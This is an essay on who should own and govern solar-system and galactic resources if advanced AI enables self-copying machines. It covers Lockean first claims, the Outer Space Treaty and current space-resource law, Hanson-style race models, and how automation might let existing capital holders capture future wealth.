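# Property and Political Order After the Singularity: Who Should Own the Sun, the Stars and the Means to Reshape Them

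## What would be divided, and why present institutions may not fit

If artificial intelligence gives individuals the power to rework planets or gather a large part of a star's light, someone will have to decide who owns the planets and the light. Philosophers and writers on AI have proposed several answers, and they disagree about who should make the rules and whether anyone could enforce them. Most start from the Singularity, a hypothetical period in which AI improves so fast that people cannot foresee how technology and the economy will change. In the usual account, this period produces superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task.

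A simple example raises most of the problems. After the Singularity, one person owns machines that can copy themselves and could take apart an asteroid or make mirrors that collect as much sunlight as falls on the whole Earth. Nobody owned the asteroid, nobody was using that sunlight, and the person broke no law in getting the machines. It is unclear whether the asteroid now belongs to that person, who would have the standing to decide, and who could enforce the decision.

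As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but nobody has a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. The arguments concern what ought to happen if such machines exist, and they don't depend on any particular date.

### How much energy and matter there is

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the standard value in the International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3* (2015). Sunlight at Earth's distance carries 1,361 watts per square metre, so Earth's disc intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. That is roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and the rest passes into space.

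Humans use a small fraction even of Earth's portion. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That averages about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts over the year.

If the Sun's output were divided equally among nine billion people, somewhat more than are alive today, each would have 4.3 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is over 2,000 times humanity's current energy use and about a quarter of the sunlight that reaches Earth. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives a lower figure for current use, about 12 trillion watts, which would raise the ratio to about 3,500, but the difference doesn't affect any argument about ownership.

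Ord also estimates the starlight available on larger scales, and the last two rows below use those estimates.

| Source of power | Total, in watts | One nine-billionth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ | About 2 kilowatts |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | About 19 megawatts |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Over 2,000 times all present human use |
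| Starlight of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | The output of about 12 Suns |
| Starlight of every galaxy within reach at light speed | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | About a ninth of the Milky Way's starlight |

Collecting the Sun's whole output would take an enormous structure. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed surrounding a star with collectors. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes what is now known as a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors, each in its own orbit. Readers often picture a solid shell instead, which Dyson called mechanically impossible. Builders of a swarm can start small and use energy from the first collectors to make the next ones.

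Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how fast machines could turn Mercury into orbiting solar collectors. The calculation starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. It assumes that a third of the energy the collectors gather returns to Mercury as usable power, and that a tenth of that power goes into throwing material off the planet. Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years, and half of Mercury's mass is suitable for making them. On these assumptions, the machines take the planet apart completely in a little over 31 years, and most of the mass leaves in the last four.

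The same figures allow an estimate of the material needed in the opening case. The design uses about eight kilograms of raw material per square metre of collector. Sunlight at Mercury's distance from the Sun is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth, so mirrors there would need about 150 billion tonnes of material to catch as much sunlight as Earth does. An iron asteroid a little over three kilometres across would supply it.

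Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year estimate assumes that people can eventually automate any task they can perform. They say that showing a machine to be compatible with physics is much easier than estimating when anyone could build it. They think the details of their model matter little so long as the feedback loop works. That seems right, but the loop is also the model's weak point. If every new collector needed a part that only a factory on Earth could make, growth would follow the factory's pace and the estimate would no longer hold.

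If the loop works, a head start matters a great deal. Someone who began mining Mercury five years after a rival would end up with a much smaller share of the planet, because the rival would do most of its mining in the final years before the material ran out. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this point to politics. A country or company with a temporary lead in technology could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system, gain about a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth, and outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. This depends on others neither copying the technology quickly nor agreeing on limits beforehand, and Forethought wants governments to consider such limits now.

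Plenty of energy would not remove the need for common rules either. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a swarm's owners would have to coordinate its orbits so that collectors do not hit or shade one another. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki (2025) studies collisional cascades in such swarms, in which debris from one collision causes more. One careless owner could therefore damage everybody's collectors. Lacki regards today's satellite constellations around Earth as a swarm at its earliest stage.

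Beyond the solar system the amounts are much larger, but the expansion of space limits what can be reached, because it carries distant galaxies away faster than anything sent from here could catch them. Ord calculates that a signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. This region holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, and it contains less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can see. *A Map of the Universe* separately puts the number of stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass at 2 × 10²¹, near the lower end of Ord's range.

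Twenty billion galaxies would be about two for every person. Most of them are much fainter than the Milky Way, though, and no spacecraft will travel at the speed of light. Ord finds that craft moving at a steady tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach 116 million galaxies, or one for roughly every 78 people, and that probes launched at 99% of light speed could reach about 4 billion. Their numbers are lower than Ord's method would give, mainly because they assume that probes coast and lose speed as space expands, and because they count only bright galaxies.

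All of this assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, which most cosmologists accept but Ord says is not settled. If it does, about three galaxies move out of reach each year. Waiting a million years would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Anyone who proposes postponing the division of space resources (the energy and matter of the solar system and of other stars and galaxies) can cite this figure.

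### Property as a bundle of rights

Lawyers and philosophers use "property" to mean more than a person's possessions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) defines it as the rules that govern access to and control of material resources and other things of value. Private property is one such system. Its rules assign particular objects to particular people, who may use and manage them as they please and exclude others, even those who need them more.

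The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main ideas of what an owner has. On one, full liberal ownership, an owner normally holds a complete set of rights over a thing. On the other, bundle theory, ownership is a collection of separate rights that the law can hand out in different combinations. Four of them matter most for space resources:

- the right to use the thing
- the right to exclude other people from it
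- the right to transfer it, by sale or gift
- the right to profit from it, for example by charging rent

Bundle theory is the more useful idea for sunlight because almost nobody could use a slice of the Sun directly, though some critics think the theory misses what ties these rights together. *Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026), a short post sketching how equal ownership might work, gives each person one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, measured in watts. A company that collected more than its own entitlement would have to rent the excess from other holders, so a holder on Earth would have the right to profit from a slice that somebody else used.

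Lawmakers could also leave out the right to transfer, making shares inalienable, so that holders could use them but not sell, pledge or give them away. Two people who both say that everyone should own a piece of the Sun may therefore disagree about whether holders should be able to sell their shares on the first day or never be able to lose them.

### What ownership rests on now

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that superintelligence would be a distinctive setting for policy, in which certain considerations deserve more weight than usual. The setting is distinctive for property because the Singularity could weaken any of the conditions on which present ownership depends: scarcity, the economy's need for human labour, and a state stronger than any of its citizens.

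Scarcity gives people a reason to have property rules, as the philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that property makes sense only where things are scarce, and the reply that people can have conflicts over things for other reasons. If machines could make nearly everything from cheap energy and common rock, the right to exclude others from a house or a tool would matter much less.

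Scarcity would probably not vanish, however. Kop (2022), in *Abundance and Equality*, expects technology to end scarcity in more and more parts of the economy, though not everywhere or for everyone, and treats scarcity and abundance as two ends of a scale along which societies move. The Sun's output is also finite. Human energy use grew by 1.7% in 2025, and if that rate continued, people would be using the Sun's entire output in about 1,800 years. If energy use instead doubled every six months, a pace Forethought mentions for an economy during an explosion in AI capability, it would take about 22 years. After that, one owner could use more of the Sun's energy only if another used less.

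The second support, labour, concerns who gets an income. Most adults today own little that earns money and live by selling their work. Because employers and armies need that work, workers and soldiers have some power to refuse. Machines that did every job better and more cheaply would remove both the wage and the power. Forethought worries about the power in particular, and suggests that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once nobody needs human labour for the economy or for war. This is a conjecture, since no society has been in that position. The point about wages is more certain. If people cannot earn wages, their living depends on what they own or what they are paid out of what others own, so the first division of resources would matter far more than it does in an economy where a person without property can still find a job.

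Property rules are effective because the state is stronger than any citizen. A title to land is valuable because a court will uphold it and the police can remove a trespasser, even a rich one. The owner of machines that can dismantle an asteroid might be able to ignore the police. Neighbours might still respect one another's claims out of mutual fear or advantage, but the claims would then depend on who could defend them.

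### Who owns, who makes the rules, and who enforces them

Proposals about the future of space resources often answer one question and leave two others open. It helps to keep them apart.

The ownership question is who holds which rights over the Sun's output, an asteroid or a distant galaxy. The rule-making question is who may decide this and who may change the decision. The enforcement question is who can compel people to obey. *Splitting the Sun Equally* answers these questions unevenly. It specifies exact ownership shares. For rule-making, it proposes a database of prices and a state-like body, but concedes that the plan may assume a single human government, which would itself be a huge challenge. On enforcement, it only briefly mentions future law enforcement systems.

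Distance also limits enforcement. Ord points out that a craft can return, or even send a signal home, only from within half the radius of the reachable region, which contains about 2 billion of the region's 20 billion galaxies. Nobody on Earth could ever learn whether settlers beyond that distance had kept to an agreement, so the settlers would have to carry any rules with them, perhaps built into their machines.

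A friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence that reliably acts on people's values or wishes, would remove the danger that the machines keep everything for themselves. It would not obviously settle how to divide resources among people, because two people may wish for the same asteroid, and an AI acting for both still needs some way to choose between them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, is an attempt to provide one.

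The oldest position on who should own what relies on original acquisition, the act by which something nobody owned becomes someone's property, and would give space resources to whoever claims or develops them first. A second expects today's wealth to carry over, so that people who own shares in AI companies now would own moons or galaxies later. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how that might fix every family's position by what its members did before advanced AI arrived. People who find this unacceptable may prefer equal shares for everyone, sellable or inalienable, or may want humanity to hold space resources in common and divide them later, when people understand the choice better. Others doubt that there will be any property to divide. The LessWrong forum post *on owning galaxies* rejects the idea that property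 rights will survive a Singularity. Commenters replied that an AI trained to follow its developers' instructions and the law might well preserve money and ownership. On rule-making and enforcement, the main division is between people who want a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, and people who would rather trust a balance among many powerful owners.

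## Ownership by whoever claims a resource first

The owner of the self-copying machines would probably argue, as homesteaders and gold miners once did, that the asteroid is theirs because nobody owned it when their machines arrived and started work. The classic defence of this argument is in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke claims that people own themselves and therefore their labour. Someone who picks a wild apple mixes that labour with the apple, and anyone who took it away would be taking the labour too. The picker therefore owns it without asking anyone. Locke thought that if people had needed everybody's consent first, they would have starved in the middle of plenty.

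Locke held that anyone claiming a resource must leave "enough and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call the Lockean proviso, and must not take more than they can use before it spoils. He compared a person who leaves enough for others to someone drinking from a river, who injures nobody because the next person still has the whole river.

Locke's argument suits space better than it suited America. European colonists used it to claim land where other people already hunted and farmed, but as far as anyone knows, nobody lives on the asteroid. At least 10²¹ stars lie within reach, so claiming one would hardly reduce the supply. The sunlight in the opening case now passes unused into space, so Locke's limit on spoilage gives no reason to leave it alone. Using machines to do the work matters little, since Locke counted the turf his servant cut as his own. That reasoning would be in doubt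 if the machines were AIs with moral claims of their own.

### How much a probe could claim

Robert Nozick, who revived Locke's theory in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He also imagined someone pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea. The pourer has mixed something they owned with the water, but the natural conclusion is that they have lost their juice. If a probe lands on one moon in a distant star system, Locke's theory gives no obvious reason why the probe's owner should get the rest of the system.

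Locke held that people own as much farmland as they till and can use the product of. By that rule, a newly landed probe would entitle its owner to little more than the landing site, though the claim would grow as the machines multiplied. By the end of Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, the machines would have handled every tonne of Mercury. But a rival who landed on the other side of Mercury in the first year could build up a claim on the same terms. Locke's rule would therefore reward the owner whose machines multiplied fastest and give almost nothing to someone who merely arrived first and planted a flag.

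Starlight fits the theory worst, because people's labour builds the collectors but does not make the star shine. The economist David Friedman suggests in *Property Rights in Space* that once a swarm of collectors surrounds the Sun, the thing worth owning would be "solid angle on the sun", the right to absorb the light that leaves in certain directions. Anyone who moved their collectors to shade yours would then violate your property. That right would protect a collector already in place, but labour alone would not justify a claim to directions where nobody has built anything.

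### Whether "enough and as good" can hold

The reachable universe is finite, which makes the proviso hard to satisfy. Suppose that claimants eventually take every star. The last claim was invalid because it left nothing for the next person. The claim before it was then also invalid, because it left the next person no star that anyone could validly take. The same reasoning invalidates every earlier claim, back to the first.

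Nozick saw this problem and weakened the condition so that people may take a thing as long as nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed open for everyone to use. For him, losing the chance to claim the thing does not count as being worse off.

This version would protect the sunlight that reaches Earth, because a swarm that darkened the planet would make people worse off. But a company could take all the rest of the Sun's output and satisfy Nozick's condition by leaving Earth's tiny portion alone. Nozick added that the condition continues to bind later owners, so the owner of the only waterhole in a desert, for instance, may not charge whatever they like. That would help people who depended on the company to survive, but would do little for people who lived comfortably on Earth and had been shut out of the rest of the Sun's output.

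G. A. Cohen objected in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick makes the wrong comparison. If one person had not taken the resource, others might have taken it, or everyone might have agreed to own it jointly. Those who did not take it may be far worse off than they would have been under those arrangements. The objection is especially strong for the Sun, because an equal share of its whole output is over two billion times an equal share of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. Nozick's condition is met if people keep the smaller share, and it gives them no claim to the larger one.

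### What secure title does for investment

The economic case for first claims rests on the ordinary advantages of property, not on what anybody deserves. Friedman notes that an owner has a reason to produce and maintain a thing, and that a scarce thing tends to go to whoever values it most, since that person will offer the most for it. The disadvantages are the effort of guarding the thing and of finding the owner to strike a deal. If the thing already exists, people also have a reason to waste effort competing to claim it. Friedman cites an argument that American homesteaders used up a large part of the land's value by settling it before it was worth farming.

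Friedman thinks one reason not to make asteroids property is that they already exist. An asteroid that people have hollowed out to live in is different, because most of its value comes from their work. Information about which minerals an asteroid contains is also valuable and costs money to get, so Friedman thinks it might make sense to give an asteroid to whoever lands on it, much as mining law does with claims on Earth.

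Reason's *Why You Can't Settle Mars or Colonize the Moon*, an opinion article in a libertarian magazine, predicts that nobody will colonise Mars without full private ownership. It proposes that a company such as SpaceX, if it built the first permanent settlement, should own an area about the size of Singapore, or 0.0005% of Mars. The company could list the land on a stock exchange to pay for the flights. But the article also describes how China, Vietnam and Singapore sell rights to use land for fixed periods of 50 to 99 years. Investors have put a great deal of money into buildings on such land, which suggests that they need secure title only for long enough to recover their costs.

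Marginal Revolution's *How to allocate space rights?* (2024) quotes a scheme of this kind for space, designed by the philosopher Rebecca Lowe. People would compete to rent plots for a limited time and would keep all the profit from permitted uses. They would get part of the rent back if they met conditions modelled on Locke's, such as using the plot in a way that helped to reduce poverty.

After the Singularity, the investment argument would justify smaller claims than it does today. The Mercury calculation starts with one square kilometre of panels, and the eventual return could be the output of a star. An investor would surely build the panels for a tiny fraction of that return. The argument is a good reason to protect what people build, along with enough of the raw resource to repay them, but it doesn't justify giving the first builder everything the machines can eventually reach.

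### The law in 2026

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars nations from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The treaty's 117 parties include the United States, China and Russia. Article I leaves all states free to explore and use space. Cheney (2020), in *Sovereignty, Jurisdiction, and Property in Outer Space*, finds a central ambiguity in the treaty, because it is hard to see how anyone can freely use ice or ore without appropriating it.

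The treaty's ban names only nations, and some lawyers conclude that private people may own celestial bodies. Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* reports that almost all experts reject this and think the ban covers individuals too. Ownership also normally depends on a government. *Resources Outside of the State* separates property rights from jurisdiction, the authority to make the rules about property. Article II denies every state territorial jurisdiction, so no state can grant title to land on Mars in the usual way. Reason's article on Mars quotes Alan Wasser and Douglas Jobes, who reply that states could merely recognise a claim that settlers had already made. No state has tried this so far.

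Lawyers are more evenly divided over material that someone has dug up and removed. On one reading, the treaty covers only empty space and the celestial bodies themselves, so a company could own the ore it extracts but never the asteroid. Property law on Earth has a similar rule, the right of capture, under which whoever catches a wild animal owns it. *Resource Extraction in Outer Space* connects this rule to a contract NASA awarded in 2023 for an inflatable device to envelop objects in space.

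The United States adopted the permissive reading in the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015, which lets its citizens own, use and sell asteroid or space resources that they obtain in line with the country's international obligations. Luxembourg passed a space resources law in 2017, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan later did the same. In 2020 NASA announced the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon, Mars and asteroids. Section 10 affirms that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Eight countries signed at first and 67 have now signed, but Russia and China have rejected the Accords. The space law scholars Michael Byers and Aaron Boley ask what "inherently" means, since the word could imply that mining is sometimes appropriation.

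Cheney describes three camps among governments. One, led by the United States and Luxembourg, accepts each country writing its own law. Another, led by Russia, objects to countries acting alone, and a third looks to the 1979 Moon Agreement, which few states have joined. Cheney concludes that states could build a system of property rights within the Outer Space Treaty, but only if they cooperate.

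They are trying to do so in the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). In July 2025 the chair and vice-chair of its working group on space resources, Freeland and Ahmed, restated the ban on national appropriation in their *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*. The draft puts wording that delegates have not settled in square brackets, including a phrase that would exclude solar energy from the definition of space resources. In October 2025 Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* listed a clause similar to section 10 of the Accords among those on which the group had not reached a common understanding.

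Freeland reported to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, in April 2026 that the group would circulate a consolidated draft by early September and hold up to six more meetings, aiming for consensus by 2027. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) gives 24 September as the planned date of the first of those meetings. Any agreement would be a recommendation, and some delegates want the preamble to state that it creates no binding rights.

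An American who owned the machines in the opening case could therefore own the iron under American law, but would have no accepted title to the asteroid. This distinction works for a few tonnes of lunar ice but fails when machines remove the whole asteroid, because nothing is left for the ban to protect. If negotiators keep the phrase about solar energy, the UN principles would also leave out sunlight, which is by far the larger resource. Any party can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice.

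### The race to be first

If a rule gives resources to whoever arrives first, people have a reason to hurry. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models such a race among space colonists who send out "seeds". Each seed settles at an "oasis", such as a star, builds up an economy there and launches more seeds. In his model, without enforceable property rights in unsettled oases, the colonists at the edge of the expansion will eventually be those who chose the fastest strategy they could sustain, because everyone slower has fallen behind.

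Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes life at the frontier of space colonization a million years from now. Colonists devote almost nothing to comfort, because those resources could go into faster growth or faster seeds. They use up each oasis with no thought for its future and launch seeds when growth there begins to slow. If every colonist did this, the frontier would leave behind failed seeds, abandoned colonies and few of the best resources, much as a wildfire burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Hanson expects more life to remain in practice, since a few colonists who stayed behind could repopulate a region.

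The prediction rests on several assumptions:

- Technology has stopped improving and is available to nearly everyone.
- No seed can reliably cross a million light years in one trip, so colonists stop often.
- Developing an oasis to launch seeds uses up resources that nobody can quickly reuse.
- Nobody coordinates the colonists once the fastest have got away.

Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that the whole package applies well to at least 5% of our descendants, and he offered the package as a baseline for thinking about other futures. A strong central government that controlled everyone who left could prevent the race, but it would have to act early. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, Hanson pointed out that the cost of catching a colonist who gets ahead of the others rises roughly exponentially with the lead.

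A simple model shows how much a race can waste. In a standard contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, n identical claimants compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Suppose that one claimant spends x and the others together spend y. The claimant's expected gain is

Vx/(x + y) − x

It pays to spend more until the last unit spent raises the expected prize by exactly one unit, which happens when

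Vy/(x + y)² = 1

Since the claimants are identical, they all spend the same amount, so y = (n − 1)x and x + y = nx. Substituting these gives x = V(n − 1)/n², and multiplying by n gives total spending of V(n − 1)/n. The table gives the results as percentages of the prize.

| Claimants | Each spends | All spend together | Each one's expected gain after costs | Each one's gain from a free equal split |
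|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% | 33% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 99% | 0.01% | 1% |

Two rivals racing for a prize waste half of it, and ten waste 90% of it. Ten claimants would each do ten times better by dividing the prize equally beforehand instead of racing.

The model assumes that the spending does nothing except help a claimant win. The waste would be smaller if the spending also produced useful rockets, if luck mattered more than effort, or if the claimants were unequal. When one of two rivals can do everything at a tenth of the other's cost, total spending falls from 50% of the prize to about 17%, because the rival with lower costs wins the whole prize ten times out of eleven.

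The model also assumes that claimants have enough resources to spend as much as it predicts, which looks badly wrong for distant galaxies. The Sun emits about one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight within reach at light speed, so claimants who launched everything from the solar system could use up only a minute fraction of the value of what they were claiming. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that the Sun's output over minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other reachable galaxy. A rough calculation supports this: one hour of sunlight could accelerate about 2.5 trillion kilograms to 99% of light speed, or some 600 kilograms for each of the 4 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg thought probes could reach at that speed. This ignores launch losses and the fuel needed to slow down.

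Hanson's colonists can waste much more because they refuel at every star, so their resources grow as they advance. *Space races* identifies this as the main difference between the models. Hanson's has many short hops, so competition acts over many generations, while long-range settlement has few generations and uses limited resources. But long-range settlers could still race. Over a billion light years, a probe at 99.9% of light speed arrives about 9 million years before one at 99%, ignoring the expansion of space, and needs about three and a half times the energy. If the first to arrive takes everything, someone may think the extra energy worth using, and a rival may then use even more to reach 99.99%.

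Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) describes a contest between a civilisation of Locusts, who only want to expand, and one of Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with happy people. The post concludes that spreading happiness is not much harder than expansion alone. This seems right if launching probes takes few resources, since the Eudaimonians can send their probes first and build good lives afterwards. It is an open question whether anyone could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to speed up probes, and Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls the likely amount of waste "pretty unclear".

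Inside the solar system, wasted energy is probably a smaller worry than the risk that rivals in a hurry will skip precautions or attack one another's launch sites. The contest model includes those losses only if someone assigns them a value.

### "Seizers keepers"

William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's essay on improving the future, thinks the world is reasonably likely to end up with ownership by first claim without ever choosing it. Under this rule, which he calls "seizers keepers," whichever country or company seizes the resources first holds them indefinitely. He thinks this is very unlikely to be the best way to allocate them and could waste almost all of the future's potential value.

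Among the stars, a seizure could last because the defender may have the advantage. Hanson assumes that an attack across interstellar space would use far more resources than the attacker could gain, so the first colonists at an oasis can repel invaders for ever. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that if star systems are this easy to defend, their first distribution could amount to lock-in, an arrangement that lasts indefinitely and that nobody can in practice change. Owners might sell or give away some systems, but the outcome would still depend heavily on who started with what. Defenders have held the advantage on Earth before, with castles and with trenches, and new weapons ended it each time. MacAskill's argument holds only if technology stops producing such surprises.

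Within the solar system, distances are short and defence may be no easier than attack. Friedman thinks a mining settlement could hold an asteroid against a ship, since it would have plenty of rock to hide behind and to throw. The rock would be little help against a rival with a million times the settlement's energy. MacAskill warns that a leader within the solar system could make a temporary lead permanent just by outgrowing everyone else.

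Such a lead might begin in launch capacity, for example. In a podcast, Forethought researchers discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, whether the country could then lock rivals out of space, and how the rivals might fight back. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, all the economic power on Earth could not compete with the owner of a Dyson swarm. A commenter on the post replied that growth on Earth alone might already give someone a decisive lead. If so, the contest over space resources would be decided before anyone reached Mercury, and rules for space would matter less than rules for whoever was ahead on Earth.

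MacAskill expects widespread settlement to happen only a short time, perhaps a few years, after people realise it is coming.

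## Carrying today's wealth into the new economy

If space settlement comes only a few years after people see it coming, those who are already rich will be best placed to pay for it. Some writers expect existing wealth to decide who gets space resources, without anyone adopting a new principle for dividing them. In their view, company shares, land and money would stay valid through the Singularity, the owners' wealth would grow with the economy, and they would spend part of it on moons, stars and eventually galaxies.

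*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the fullest economic argument for expecting this. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality grows without limit unless a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but probably right about a future in which machines can do all the work.

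### How capital could take nearly all income

Economists split income between labour, which earns wages, and capital, which earns profits and interest. In rich countries capital's share has historically stayed between 20% and 40%, even though people have far more machines than their ancestors. The usual explanation is that machines need workers. A person with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so adding hammers lowers the return on each one and makes hands more valuable.

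Robots that can hold the hammers would end this. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace one input with the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms raise the ratio of machines to workers by σ%. In the standard model, where firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output,

capital income / labour income = c × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

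where c is a constant. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, and capital's share falls as capital accumulates. When σ is above 1 the share rises. The table starts from a capital share of one third.

| Capital per worker, compared with today | Capital's share if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 times | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
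| 10,000 times | 0.005% | 33% | 98% |

Most estimates put σ well below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 of them to argue against Piketty's account of the past. They forecast that full automation will push σ above 1, after which robots will stay useful however many there are.

The economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, but not that it will reach 100%. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that capital would have to keep growing for ever, as the right-hand column requires, and that people add capital only while its return covers what their machines lose in value each year, plus a few per cent for waiting. Fast progress makes machines obsolete quickly, so Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year. Capital would then have to return more than 33% a year at every stage of its growth,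 so a factory would have to be able to replace itself in about three years. If returns ever fell below that, capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%. This is a fair objection to a forecast for the next few decades, but it is weaker over centuries. Once technology stopped improving, machines would no longer go out of date, and the required return would fall to perhaps a quarter of Albrecht's figure.

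People might also go on paying for human work because a human does it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), a follow-up by Trammell, shows how strong this effect could be with a simple formula for a person's satisfaction:

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can give up to ten times as much total satisfaction as human services, such as live concerts. But people tire of machine-made goods as they pile up, while the supply of human services stays fixed. With one unit of human services, human workers receive 9% of all spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten.

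Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) quotes another way to reach the same result, in which capital becomes so abundant that, like air, it has no price. That could happen to robots, but it is less likely to happen to sunlight once people are using all of it.

Trammell still expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, for three reasons. First, time spent at a human concert can't be spent on far better machine-made entertainment, so people might skip the concert even if it were free. Second, armies and rival advertisers always want more than their competitors have. Third, some people would never run out of uses for capital, such as a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible. The third reason seems the strongest for galaxies, since nobody needs a galaxy to live comfortably.

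None of this gives anyone ownership of a star yet. Owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income today. Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low for a long time, then presumably rise to 100% once people have filled the available space with solar panels and factories. Income would then go to whoever owns the energy and matter. Today's shareholders own no energy or matter in space, so they would have to claim or buy it while they still had an advantage. The continuity view therefore depends on some rule for first claims.

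### Whether the same people would stay rich

Stock wealth is much more concentrated than housing wealth, and about 42% of Americans own no stock. The table below divides the Milky Way's roughly 400 billion stars among Americans in proportion to the stock they held in 2023, using Trammell and Patel's figures.

| Group of Americans | Part of all publicly traded stock they own | Stars per person |
|---|---|---|
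| Richest 1% | 54% | About 64,000 |
| Next 9% | 39% | About 5,100 |
| Next 40% | 6% | About 180 |
| Poorer half | 1% | About 24 |

The gap would then widen, because small differences in saving compound and wages would not rise to offset them. Suppose two equal fortunes earn 30% a year, and one owner reinvests everything while the other spends a tenth of the income. After a century, the first fortune is about ten times as large as the second. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, importing machines for underused workers. Trammell and Patel expect countries' incomes per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

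Landowning aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government, but within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) uses their decline to argue that people who own today's capital may not own tomorrow's. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital, and most of the gains went to newcomers. Investors could not buy a share of every firm, because the fastest-growing ones often needed only a small loan or investment to start and then grew by reinvesting their profits.

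The original owners' final share depends heavily on how much of the new wealth goes to newcomers. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to reach the Sun's full output. If the economy also doubles 44 times and newcomers capture 1% of the new wealth each time, the original owners still hold 80% of all wealth at the end. If newcomers capture 10%, the original owners hold about a tenth. The 2024 essay's guess is that incumbents today probably keep less than half of new value. If the original owners kept exactly half, they would finish with about three millionths of the total.

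Trammell and Patel think the leak of wealth to new founders will mostly stop. Founders now make new fortunes, but once AIs start the companies, each new company will belong to whoever owns the AI that started it. This differs from the Industrial Revolution, when aristocrats did not own the industrialists. The disagreement on this point depends on whether AIs can hold property themselves, which a later section covers.

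### The case for keeping existing titles

Trammell and Patel don't welcome the outcome they predict, and they propose a steep worldwide tax on capital to prevent it. Others see advantages in letting existing property titles continue, since nobody has to seize anything or agree on a new division of the world while the technology is arriving. Continuity also protects people who relied on promises, such as a retired teacher who went without other things for decades on the understanding that her pension fund, which holds shares, would pay out.

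The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that their AI systems, and any systems those AIs built, would always have certain benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson calls this much harder and riskier than relying on contract law. Older generations could save for retirement and pay younger ones, including machines, to maintain particular loyalties. If courts enforced such contracts consistently for long enough, later generations would hesitate to break them, because that might make people doubt every other contract their own society needed.

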